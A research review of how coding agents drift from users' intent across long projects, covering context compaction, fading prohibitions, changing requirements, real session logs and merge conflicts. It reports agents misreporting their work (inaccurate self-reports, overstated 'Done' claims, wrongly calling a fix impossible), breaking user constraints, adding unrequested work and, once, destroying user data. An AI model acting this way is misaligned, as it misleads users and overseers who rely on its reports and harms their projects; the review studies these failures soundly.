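An agent can lose an instruction from its summary without later violating it. In the real coding sessions, half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again. Of the 24 that did, the agent violated 7 (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

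Ordinary task scores would not reveal such losses either. Salle and colleagues varied how soon the software compacted the history, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction was frequent or rare. On these benchmarks the goal never changes and the agent's progress is saved in its files, so the agent can usually find what it needs there. A program can therefore pass its tests even if the agent has lost the user's instructions about how to write it.

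*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) provides stronger evidence that compaction can change an agent's course, though mainly from one case. A simulated user asked an agent running Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, to deal with unwanted line breaks in text copied from a terminal. The agent found a way to clean the text automatically and decided to use it, but its software compacted the history before the agent had written the code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the direct fix was impossible.

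The researchers reran the session many times from just before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent carried out its original decision in all 15 runs. With the standard summary, it did so in only 13 of 35. Their own method, which keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible messages word for word, raised this to 24 of 35.

The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summariser did not receive. Of the 35 standard summaries, 26 described the fix as impossible, without qualification. Some agents then treated this claim as something they had confirmed themselves. With a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept to the decision in 0 of 20 runs with standard summaries and 14 of 20 with a version of the researchers' method.

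Woolford and Suzuki chose this case because the agent had lost its decision, so these figures don't show how often compaction causes such losses. The case suggests that compaction could affect what the user asks for as well as the work. A user who hears that a feature is impossible may withdraw the request. The feature would then disappear from the intent record, and the work would appear to match what the user wants.

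### Prohibitions that fade

Agents also break rules that are still in the context window. In ProgramBench, 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models stop following rules as a conversation gets longer. Each of 12 models played an assistant investigating a fault in a web application. At the second turn, it read a file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including the incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as no bullet points, no code blocks and no use of the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against each rule. Each model usually had 30 trials at each conversation length.

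Gamage concludes that models break prohibitions more often as a conversation goes on but keep meeting requirements. In the clearest example, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included the required incident number every time. The table compares the four models for which Gamage published separate results for each rule. These runs did not include the extra tool descriptions that Gamage added in another part of the experiment.

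| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | No bullet points, turn 25 | Incident number, turn 5 | Incident number, turn 25 | Lowest of the other four prohibitions, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 63% | 37% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Gemma obeyed every rule, and the other models obeyed most prohibitions except the one on bullet points. Not all requirements persisted either, as Qwen 3.5 ended less than half of its replies with the required marker at every conversation length. The experiment therefore shows that models can stop following a rule against something they tend to do, such as using bullet points in a report, within 25 turns. It is weaker evidence about prohibitions in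 general, and none of the eight rules concerned the content of the work.

Gamage favors the explanation that the rule has to compete for the model's attention with more and more later text. Imitation could also explain the pattern. A reply that contains the incident number gives the model an example to copy, whereas a reply without bullet points doesn't show that the model was following a rule. Once the model has used bullet points, it may also keep using them, much as the models in the running-total task made more errors after seeing their own. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every few turns but reports no test of this, and the goal reminders described earlier had mixed results.

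The experiment also shows that obeying one rule is poor evidence of obeying another. At turn 25, a check for only the incident number would have passed every Mistral report, including the 80% that broke the rule on bullet points. Similarly, in the budgeting app, a check that every requested screen exists would miss an unwanted change to the bank import. An intent record should therefore list each prohibition separately, with its own check.

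### Requirements that change

The rules in these experiments stayed the same, whereas the user of the budgeting app replaced one requirement and withdrew another. IntentFlux, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests how well models handle such changes. It turns tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems and database queries, into conversations in which a simulated user keeps revising the request.

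If G is the current set of requirements, the user can change it in three ways:

- adding g gives G ∪ {g};
- deleting g gives G \ {g};
- replacing g with g′ gives (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}.

Suppose G is {monthly budgets, e-mail summary}. If the user switches to weekly budgets and drops the e-mail summary, G becomes {weekly budgets}. In IntentFlux's terms, the monthly budgets are a variant, a plausible value that the user later replaces, and the e-mail summary is a decoy, a plausible requirement that the user later withdraws. The researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the grade. Every conversation ends with the requirements of the original task, so the original tests can still grade the result.

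Eight models attempted the same 125 tasks in several versions. One version gave the final requirements in a single message, while the others reached the same requirements through a conversation, with more variants and decoys in the harder ones. All eight models did worse in the conversations. They fully completed 58% to 64% of tasks with a single message, 29% to 45% in the easiest conversations and 18% to 26% in the hardest. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fell from 59% to 18%. Even with a single message, about 66% was close to the highest possible result, because 42 of the tasks are graded on a sliding scale on which full marks are rare.

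Harder conversations were also longer. In a preliminary study with a larger set of tasks, they averaged 13 turns at the easiest level and 37 at the hardest. To test whether length was the cause, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B conversations with the same number of turns but no changes. The first message contained all the final requirements, and the later ones only confirmed that nothing had changed.

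| Version of the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final requirements in a single message | 0.778 |
| Same requirements, followed by turns that change nothing | 0.734 |
| Conversation of the same length with changed requirements | 0.469 |

The extra turns lowered the score by 0.044, which is 14% of the total fall of 0.309, so length alone is not the main cause. On the mathematics problems, however, the extra turns lowered the score as much as the changed requirements did.

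It is harder to say how much of the remaining fall comes from the changes themselves. In the conversations with changes, the final requirements were also spread over many messages, while the comparison version gave them all at the start. Some of the 0.265 difference may therefore come from the older problem of instructions arriving in pieces. Separating the two effects would require a third version in which the user reveals the final requirements one at a time and never revises them.

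Agents sometimes fail because they notice a change but apply it to the wrong part of the work, rather than because they keep following a stale requirement. Zhang and colleagues inspected the conversations and found that agents often did leave out a requirement that the user had deleted. In tasks that required calling a tool, a common mistake after a replacement was to put the new value in the wrong field. In the budgeting app, that would be like the user asking for weekly budgets and the agent changing the e-mail summary to weekly while leaving the budgets monthly.

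The benchmark also included 100 tasks in which an agent used tools to handle deliveries, travel bookings and other services. Changed requirements lowered Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.697 to 0.594. When the user restated the complete final request at the end, the score rose to 0.720. The agent completed 19% of tasks perfectly in all three versions, so the changes affected how many parts of a task it got right rather than how often it got everything right.

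### Keeping a list of current requirements

Users rarely restate a whole project, so Zhang and colleagues tested a way to do it automatically. In their system, StateForge, a tracker model updates a list of active requirements after every user message. When the user replaces or deletes a requirement, the tracker also removes any conclusions the agent had drawn from it. StateForge then places the updated list just before the user's latest message in the agent's input.

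This raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.367 to 0.467 on conversations of medium difficulty. These scores come from different runs from the 0.469 above and are not comparable with it. Two existing systems that shorten the history made little difference, scoring 0.354 and 0.392. A shortened history can contain both monthly and weekly budgets without making clear which the user still wants.

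The list may have helped for reasons other than its form. In a later set of runs, the researchers compared StateForge with two simpler recaps that used the same number of model calls. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, differences too small to distinguish from chance. The list's accuracy clearly did matter, because the agent's score rose to 0.551 when it received the exact final requirements instead of the tracker's estimate.

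The tracker can be smaller than the agent. A tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion, though one with 2 billion did much worse. But any tracker can only estimate what the user wants. An intent record that the user has checked is closer to the exact list, so it is useful for guiding the work as well as measuring divergence.

Even with the exact list, the agent scored far below the 0.778 it achieved when the final requirements came in a single message. The main difference was that the old conversation was still in its context window. This suggests that after many changes, starting a new session with the current list may work better than continuing to correct the agent in the old one. In a long project, this would solve only part of the problem, because the files would still contain work based on the old requirements.

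### Changes that the user does not announce

In IntentFlux, the user states every change. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption in its benchmark, Drift-Bench++. The simulated users may give a misleading first request, change their minds without saying so, and lose patience with an agent that keeps asking questions. The agent shops online or handles customer requests for a retailer or an airline.

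One shopper wants black jeans of a certain size and style for less than $20, and 14 products qualify. The shopper asks only for "options that fit my budget", which leaves 25 possible products. The agent has to ask about the price to find the right 14.

A typical user starts with 10 points of patience. Each question takes away two points and each rejected proposal takes away four, while searching the shop uses none. The agent can therefore ask five questions, or make two wrong proposals and ask one question, before it has to submit its best answer.

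The user may also change their mind during the conversation, sometimes because one of the agent's questions makes them reconsider. Suppose the shopper now prefers blue jeans. If the agent asks about colour, the shopper will say blue but won't mention that this is a change. An agent that settled the colour earlier has little reason to ask again.

The table shows the share of tasks that agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed, first with a user whose wishes stayed the same and then with one who could change their mind. The third agent also keeps track of what it has learned about the user and carries lessons from one task to the next.

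| Tasks | Agent that asks nothing | Agent that asks questions | Agent that also tracks and learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 61.6% → 52.5% | 62.5% → 54.8% | 62.7% → 58.0% |
| Retail service | 73.4% → 49.9% | 86.9% → 67.6% | 86.4% → 71.4% |
| Airline service | 56.9% → 46.6% | 62.5% → 55.3% | 63.1% → 59.5% |

Unannounced changes to the user's wishes lowered every score. The second and third agents did about equally well when those wishes stayed the same, so tracking and learning added almost nothing in that case. The third agent's scores fell less in all three settings when the wishes could change. An agent's success with a fixed request therefore doesn't fully predict how well it will cope with a user who changes their mind.

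The benchmark also checks whether a failed answer would have satisfied the request the user had just abandoned. The score for such stale answers was 66% to 74% for these three agents in retail service, compared with 8% to 10% in online shopping. This score measures the influence of old requirements more directly than the overall fall in IntentFlux does. Because the two settings differ so much, no single figure describes how often stale requirements cause failure.

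Some of these failures are not the agent's fault, because the agent can discover an unannounced change only by asking. In the retail and airline tasks, the change may even come after the agent has altered an order or a booking. Drift-Bench++ therefore measures how well the agent and the user stay in agreement, and a poor result may reflect the user's silence as much as the agent's ability.

How the user communicated had a large effect. On identical retail tasks, the agent that asked questions succeeded 77% of the time with "dependent" users, who have extra patience and reveal two requirements per answer, but only 41% of the time with "avoidant" users, who have less patience and decline to answer half of the questions. These users are designed characters, so the figures don't predict how often the agent would succeed with real ones. But they show that a project's divergence can't be attributed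 to the model without knowing what the user told it.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues examined 16,596 multi-turn sessions recorded over ten weeks on an unnamed commercial agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between the request and what the user wanted. Together, the mismatched sessions included all the main kinds of miscommunication and change in the benchmark. They also involved more tool calls and received lower ratings than comparable sessions without a mismatch.

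The 23.7% may not hold for the sessions on which the judges disagreed, which probably include the less clear cases. The company's policy prevents it from releasing the data, so other researchers can't check the classification. The records span ten weeks, but the analysis treats each session separately, so it can't show whether the user corrected a misunderstanding the next day or the misunderstanding was still in the work weeks later.

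## What do records of real projects show from one session to the next?

Tang and colleagues, whose failure percentages appear in the opening section, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). For each session, they checked whether the next one in the same repository also went wrong. No other large study comes as close to showing whether problems carry over from one session to the next.

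### Finding the episodes

Developers had exported 14,789 of the sessions to public repositories with a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 are from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and come from the first release of the collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026).

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only alongside an instruction in turn 3. It had to support every episode of misalignment with quotations from the log. A second pass checked whether the quotations supported the claim, and kept 16,118 of 29,896 episodes. In many of the rejected episodes, GPT-5.4 had faulted the agent for not doing something that it could have done outside the visible log. In others, it had criticised behaviour that had not bothered the developer.

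Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. The model's labels for the episodes are less reliable. They matched the experts' labels for cause in 72% of a sample and for severity in 64%.

### Seven forms and what they cost

Tang and colleagues sort the episodes into seven forms, four of which appeared earlier in this report (broken constraints, misread requests, faulty code and work beyond the request). The other three are inaccurate self-reports (22.6% of episodes), wrong diagnoses of the project (11.6%) and commands that fail because they are malformed or unsuited to the user's system (2.9%). In one inaccurate self-report, a developer asked whether a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, and in the next message the developer reported an error about a missing database column.

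In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was that the developer spent extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking the build. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes destroyed existing users' data.

Although damage was low, only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution within the session. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer complained, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. Developers report failures more often than they confirm fixes, so many of the other episodes may also have been resolved. Any that were not left a fault in the files that the next session started from.

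The method finds only problems that developers pushed back on, so it probably misses more small bugs, which developers can fix by hand, than broken rules. The count of episodes also depends on how closely developers check the work. If they stopped checking, the count would fall even if the agents were no better.

### A falling rate and a changing mix

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate fell by about 0.8 episodes per 100 user messages each month. Better models are a likely reason, but the mix of sessions also changed. Command-line sessions, which came mostly from the later months, had about 5 episodes per 100 messages, compared with about 13 for sessions in a code editor.

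Over the same period, broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work shrank. The total was falling, so the two problems with growing shares did not necessarily become more common. The trend for broken constraints is firmer because it holds separately in editors and on the command line, whereas the trend for self-reports is not statistically significant in either setting alone. Inaccurate self-reports make up 26.7% of episodes on the command line and 20.4% in editors, so the move towards the command line may explain part of the growth in their share.

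### Does one bad session lead to another?

When a session had at least one episode of misalignment, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any.

To see what this could mean over a longer project, one can treat the sessions as a two-state chain. Each session is either misaligned or not, and the chance of misalignment depends only on the session before. In the long run, the share of misaligned sessions, π, has to reproduce itself:

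π = 0.519π + 0.336(1 − π)

This gives π = 0.336/0.817, or 0.41. The influence of one session on the next is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.519 − 0.336 = 0.183. Each further session multiplies this influence by 0.183, so after two sessions it is 0.183², or 0.03.

| Sessions later | Chance of misalignment after a misaligned session | Chance after any other session | Difference in the chain | Difference if projects vary but sessions don't affect each other |
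|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.519 | 0.336 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.397 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.415 | 0.409 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

If the chain were right, a bad session would have almost no effect three sessions later, and about 41% of sessions would be misaligned however long the project lasted. But the chain assumes the two probabilities never change. Even if the risk rose from month to month, a chain fitted to the average would still predict that the share of misaligned sessions levels off.

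The last column shows a different explanation, in which projects vary in difficulty, like Zhao's easy and hard tasks, and no session affects any other. Suppose half of all sessions belong to difficult projects, where each session has a 62% chance of misalignment, and half belong to easy projects, where the chance is 20%. A misaligned session is more likely to come from a difficult project, and so is the session after it, because both belong to the same project. The chance of misalignment is therefore 52% after a misaligned session and 34% after any other, almost exactly what Tang and colleagues observed.

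A project could be difficult in this sense because its code is confusing, its sessions are long and give more opportunity for error, or its developer complains readily. Such differences seem to last. Baumann and colleagues classified each session by the user's behaviour, and on average 74.5% of a user's sessions were of that user's most common type. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and attributed 8% to 16% of the variation in three measures of how agents plan and report their work to differences between repositories. To explain the whole pattern, project differences would have to account for about 18% of the variation in misalignment. The two studies measure different things, so this shows only that differences of roughly the necessary size are plausible.

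Comparing sessions that are further apart could separate the two explanations. The difference should soon vanish if one session influences the next, but persist if projects simply vary. Tang and colleagues publish the comparison only for adjacent sessions. Another test would be to shuffle the order of the sessions within each repository, which would remove any effect of one session on the next but keep the effect of project differences.

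Particular forms of misalignment also recur. Among pairs of neighbouring sessions that both went wrong, a failed command was 4.1 times as likely as usual in the second session if there had been one in the first, and faulty code was 1.6 times as likely. Tang and colleagues suggest that these problems return until someone deals with their source. In one of their examples, the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell did not accept. An agent that starts the next session without the old conversation could easily make the same mistake, and it would do so because the cause remained rather than because the second error built on the first.

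Even proof of carry-over would not show the cumulative divergence, because the chain records complaints, not the state of the work. Suppose the user of the budgeting app complains about the monthly budgets in one session, gets no fix, and then works on other screens for ten sessions. Those ten sessions would count as free of misalignment, even though the app still has monthly budgets.

### How much agent-written code do users keep?

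SWE-chat can show how much of an agent's code the developer kept, a measure that does not depend on complaints. It links each session to the commit, or saved version of the project, that the developer made afterwards. Its September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

Baumann and colleagues calculate this share in two ways. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines but later overwrites 10 of them, and the user keeps 60 of the remaining 90. Code survival is 60/90, or 67%, because it counts only the lines left when the agent finished. Coding efficiency is 60/100, or 60%, because it also counts the lines the agent overwrote. In the real sessions, code survival was 65.4% and coding efficiency was 59.4%. Most of the lost code was code the user chose not to keep.

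In the first release, from April 2026, coding efficiency was only 44.3%. Agents may have improved since, but the collection also grew from 205 to 707 repositories and added a wider range of agents, so the two figures cover different groups of users as well as different months.

Higher survival can mean that the agent's work was better or that the user checked it less. This ambiguity is clearest in vibe coding, which Baumann and colleagues define as sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code. Code survival was 69.9% in these sessions, compared with 62.6% when the user and the agent both contributed. But vibe-coded commits also introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line, according to a scanner that looks for known patterns. This suggests that some of the extra code survived because nobody examined it closely, although people may also use vibe coding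 for different kinds of software. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months, so average survival could rise even if the agents and the way people use them in each mode stayed the same.

The data omits sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent did, which makes code survival look higher. Some code counted as deleted may also survive in another form, though Baumann and colleagues checked 100 such deletions and found nothing similar in the saved version in 92 cases. They could match only 47.7% of sessions to saved lines clearly enough for this analysis.

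The survival rate also excludes changes made after the commit, so a line that the user commits on Monday and removes three weeks later still counts as kept. In the budgeting app, if the user commits all the agent's code, its survival rate is 100%, even if the app is at a distance of 0.50 from current intent.

### Pushback and changes of mind

Users of Claude Code pushed back in about 46% of turns, or 50% counting interruptions. The rate was about the same whether or not they were vibe coding, so people who let the agent write all the code are not passive. They may be reacting to how the program behaves without reading its code.

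These figures differ from the 5 episodes per 100 messages that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, probably mostly because the two studies count different things. Tang and colleagues count a misunderstanding once, however many messages it takes to settle, and require evidence that the agent departed from an instruction or intention. Baumann and colleagues count every pushback message, including those in which the user simply changes direction. They also classified messages with a small model that agreed with human experts on whether a message was pushback in only 79% of a test sample.

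Baumann and colleagues label a user a "mind changer" for a session if the user's main pattern is to redirect the session's overall goal. The label applied to 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the others, which implies about 7% overall. This is a share of sessions, not of people, and it probably understates how often intent changes over a project. For example, a user who opens a new session in week 3 by asking for weekly budgets instead of monthly ones has a single stable goal in that session. Detecting the change requires a comparison with earlier sessions, but the label is assigned from one session at a time.

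### What agents' closing summaries leave out

A user who doesn't read the code depends heavily on the agent's closing summary of its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these summaries with logs of the agents' actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims. On average, the summaries referred to 9.4% of the actions.

They also gave a language model only the summary and asked it to reconstruct what kinds of action the agent had taken. The reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is perfect. A summary has to be shorter than the log, so even an accurate one can score low. Listing four of 59 actions correctly, and nothing else, would score only 0.13. These results show how little of the process a summary covers, but not whether it omits what the user needs to know. Summaries were only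 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The study also finds that summaries resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent has departed from it. This would worry anyone trying to detect divergence, but the way the study measures resemblance produces part of the pattern. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, anything a summary shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the summary cannot look closer to the plan than to the log. It can do so only when the work has departed from the plan. Some association would therefore appear even if agents always summarised their work the same way.

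*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents' reports leave out important facts. Agents worked on 37 benchmark tasks in four stages, from investigating a fault to assessing the remaining risks. The researchers then asked questions about failures, decisions and progress. A model that read only the agents' reports answered 52.0% correctly, compared with 92.7% for one that read the full record. The difference was about as large for questions that two other models considered relevant to a supervisor. In one task, an agent had noticed that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its progress reports did not convey this.

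The number of facts that readers could not recover from the reports rose from 9.4 at the first stage to 22.3 at the fourth, and most of those were left over from earlier stages. This is one of the few measurements of a problem building up as work goes on, though part of the rise came from there being more to report. The tasks were also much shorter than weeks of work. The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked, so a user can learn much more by asking them before a session ends.

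A summary can also be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat by hand and found that 37.2% contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository.

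False claims of this kind can reach later sessions through the project's files. In one project, an agent added four items to a list of six and recorded the total as 14 in the status file. The agent corrected the number after the user asked how six had become 14. If the user had not asked, the next agent would have read the wrong total. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages (median three) to deal with a disputed claim.

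Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim with the record. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The detector uses GPT-6 Astra, which found 60% when simply asked to look for such claims. A report that passes this check can still describe work the user doesn't want, as with the research papers that matched their code.

### Are developers checking less?

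If developers review AI-written code less carefully over time, complaints could fall and more of the code could survive even as divergence grows. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after AI agents began contributing to their projects through pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before accepting them. The study also followed 228 developers in repositories without agent activity.

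After developers started using agents, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way in the comparison repositories, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. Without that comparison, the decline would probably have looked like an effect of the agents. Developers who worked with agents also tested slightly more and wrote 76.8% longer pull request descriptions.

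This is good evidence that agents don't greatly change the review habits of the people who work alongside them. It is weaker evidence that AI has nothing to do with the decline, because developers in the comparison group may have used AI tools that leave no trace in a repository, and AI could then have contributed to the decline in both groups. Whatever the cause, less detailed reviews make it easier for divergence to go unnoticed.

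The volume of code may matter more than individual habits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Management had set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer, and by the end most pull requests were AI-written. Pull requests roughly tripled in total, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews filled much of the gap.

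According to these figures, the number of pull requests that nobody at the company reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests lighter review did not cause many obvious failures. But people reverse a change only when they notice a problem, so a feature that works but isn't what the user wanted may stay in place. The study has no comparison company, so it cannot show how much of the decline in human review would have happened without AI.

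Developers' own accounts are more reassuring. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combines 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers. It reports that developers plan before letting an agent write code, then check everything it produces. Many sessions in the SWE-chat records now depart from this pattern, though those records come from early adopters, who may work differently from the developers in the survey.

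### Following one project for weeks

No diary or field study appears to have followed projects for weeks while repeatedly measuring how far the work was from what the user wanted. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) observed 19 people working with agents on their own continuing projects, but only for a single session of about 40 minutes each. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) used two years of records from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote much more code and also deleted much more. The records don't show whether they deleted code to correct the AI, because they had changed their minds, or to tidy up.

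The most direct observation comes from a university course. *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (2026) reports that student teams could soon produce working software with coding agents, but that their requirements, design decisions, tests and code "increasingly drifted apart" as the projects went on. This is consistent with divergence accumulating over time, but the paper doesn't measure the drift and mentions it only as the reason for designing a new working method. Student projects can also become disorganized without AI. *AI Where It Matters* (2025), a study of where developers want AI support, lists drift benchmarks and better ways of maintaining goals across sessions among the research still needed.

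SWE-chat already contains much of the material for such a study. It has dated user messages and successive versions of the same projects over as much as eight months. Researchers could collect the users' instructions from the messages and check each version against those that still applied. They would also need to ask users about wishes they never typed and requirements they dropped without saying so. It would be better to ask during the project, because someone who has used the finished app for a month may no longer remember wanting anything else.

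## What can version control and related engineering methods measure?

Developers use version control software to save the state of a project's files whenever they choose. Without these saved versions, researchers could not check the project's past states against the user's instructions. The most common version control program is Git, which works on any text, so novelists and scientists can use it too.

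### Saved versions, branches and merges

Each saved version, or commit, holds the files' contents along with a date, an author and a short message. Git can compare any two commits and produce a diff, which lists the lines added or removed between them. A diff gives an exact count of changed lines, but a high count may only mean that the agent did a large job the user had asked for. Code survival is also measured by comparing versions, so it has the same limitation.

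A branch is a separate line of versions. A user can start one to redesign the budgeting app's screens without disturbing the working app. The last version that the branch and the original line share is their common ancestor. Merging combines the two lines by comparing each with that ancestor. If only one line has changed a passage, Git keeps the change. If both have changed it in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict and a person has to choose.

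Suppose one branch has the line "budgets: weekly" and the other has "budgets: monthly". Comparing the two lines shows that they differ, but not which one is new. If the common ancestor has "monthly", someone must have changed the line in the first branch, so the merge keeps "weekly".

### Intent and work as two branches

The user's intent and the AI's work are like two branches that split from the point where they last agreed. Suppose the budgeting app met all ten original requirements in week 3, just before the user's two changes. The table compares that version with the user's intent and the app as they stood in week 6.

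| Item | Week 3 (common ancestor) | Intent in week 6 | App in week 6 | Source of the mismatch | Result of an automatic merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | monthly | weekly | monthly | user's change | weekly |
| E-mail summary | yes | no | yes | user's change | no |
| R2 and R9 | yes | yes | no | agent's change | no |
| Savings-goal screen | no | no | yes | agent's change | yes |

The distance between the app and current intent is still 0.50, but comparing both with their common ancestor shows where the six mismatches came from. Three arose because the user's changes never reached the app (the budgets count twice), and the other three because the agent changed something the user wanted left alone. A user who sees mostly ignored changes should check whether the agent has the current requirements, while one who sees mostly broken features should test more.

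The last column shows where the comparison fails. Git treats both branches as equally legitimate, so an automatic merge would accept the loss of R2 and R9 as deliberate. But the user wants the work to follow their intent, not a combination of the two.

Version control also can't compare intent with the work until someone writes the intent down. Even then, a line-by-line comparison is useless because a requirement and the code that meets it are different kinds of text. Intent and the work are not independent branches, because users revise what they want in response to the work. In many projects, the two branches also have no common ancestor, because the work never met the whole brief.

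### Does time apart predict conflict?

If intent and work behave like branches, studies of real merges suggest that the time since the user's last check is a weak guide to how far they have diverged. These studies repeat past merges from public projects and record which ones produce conflicts.

*Attributes that may raise the occurrence of merge conflicts* (Menezes, Trindade and colleagues, 2021) analysed 182,273 merges from 80 projects. Conflicts occurred in 6% of merges when the branches had been apart for less than a day and in 25% when they had been apart for more than 30 days. The conflict rate varied more with the number of files changed on the incoming branch, from 2% for one file to 33% for more than 30 files.

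Older branches also tend to contain more changes, so some of the apparent effect of age may come from size. Dias, Borba and Barreto (2020), in *Understanding predictive factors for merge conflicts*, separated the two effects in 73,504 merges from web applications written in Ruby or Python. With the other factors in their model held constant, making the branches older by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) would raise a Ruby merge's chance of conflict from the average of 13.4% to 13.9%. Increasing the number of changed files by one standard deviation would raise it from 13.4% to 33.4%.

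Age had a larger effect in the Python projects, but still a smaller one than the number of files. Conflicts were much more likely if both branches had changed the same part of the application, such as the page for blog posts and the code behind it. A long gap between finishing one branch and the other did not make conflicts more likely. In the Python sample, longer gaps were associated with fewer conflicts in two of three models, according to the study's online tables.

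The largest study, *Predicting Merge Conflicts in Collaborative Software Development* (Owhadi-Kareshk, Nadi and Rubin, 2019), found no link between a branch's age and merge conflicts. It examined 267,657 merges in seven programming languages. In every language, the correlation between conflict and a branch's duration was 0.01 or less, compared with 0.52 to 0.60 for the number of files changed on both branches. However, the study also found slightly fewer conflicts when branches had more changed lines, which contradicts the other studies, so its way of measuring branches may have hidden some real effects, including that of age.

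The indicators that developers expected to predict merge conflicts did not predict them well either. *Indicators for Merge Conflicts in the Wild* (Leßenich, Siegmund and colleagues, 2018) tested seven indicators that developers had suggested in a survey, including the number of commits and the size of the change. Across 21,488 merges in Java projects, the indicators' correlations with the number of conflicts ranged from 0.13 to 0.43. A model that combined indicators explained only 4% of the variation.

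Two of their cases help explain why. In one, both branches had changed the same 927 files but merged without conflict because both had replaced tabs with spaces throughout the project. In another, only six commits produced 54 conflicts because the branches had given the same variables different names. The number of conflicts therefore depends on how often incompatible edits touch the same text, which can be a poor guide to how serious the disagreement is.

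The conflict rate also varies with the size of the change in agents' work. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 unmerged pull requests from agents and found that 27.7% conflicted with the main branch. The rate was about 10% for changes of around two lines, nearly 30% for around 25 lines, and 32% to 33% for medium-sized changes. Leaving out merged pull requests probably makes the overall rate too high, and the study did not test the effect of a pull request's age.

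Pull requests from AI agents can also conflict with one another. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) combined pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time and found conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. The two groups came from separate samples of projects, so differences between the projects may explain part of this gap. In about 42% of the conflicting files, one pull request deleted the file and the other edited it, or each created its own version of it.

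For someone who works with an agent for weeks, these results suggest checking the work after a certain amount of change rather than a certain number of days. The riskiest features are probably those whose requirements and code have both changed since the last check. These are inferences, because none of these studies compared work with its user's intent.

### Clean merges that contradict each other

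Git compares text, so it doesn't detect contradictions between changes in different places. Suppose one agent switches the budgeting app to weekly budgets while another, on a separate branch, adds a warning for overspending. The warning compares a month's spending with the budget, which was monthly when the agent wrote the warning. The changes are in different files and merge without a conflict. The app then compares a month's spending with a week's budget and warns people who have kept to their limit.

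Xu and colleagues distinguish this kind of semantic conflict from a textual conflict, which Git reports, and a build conflict, which stops the merged program from compiling. A build conflict can occur, for example, when one agent changes a function to require an extra piece of information and another adds code that calls the function the old way.

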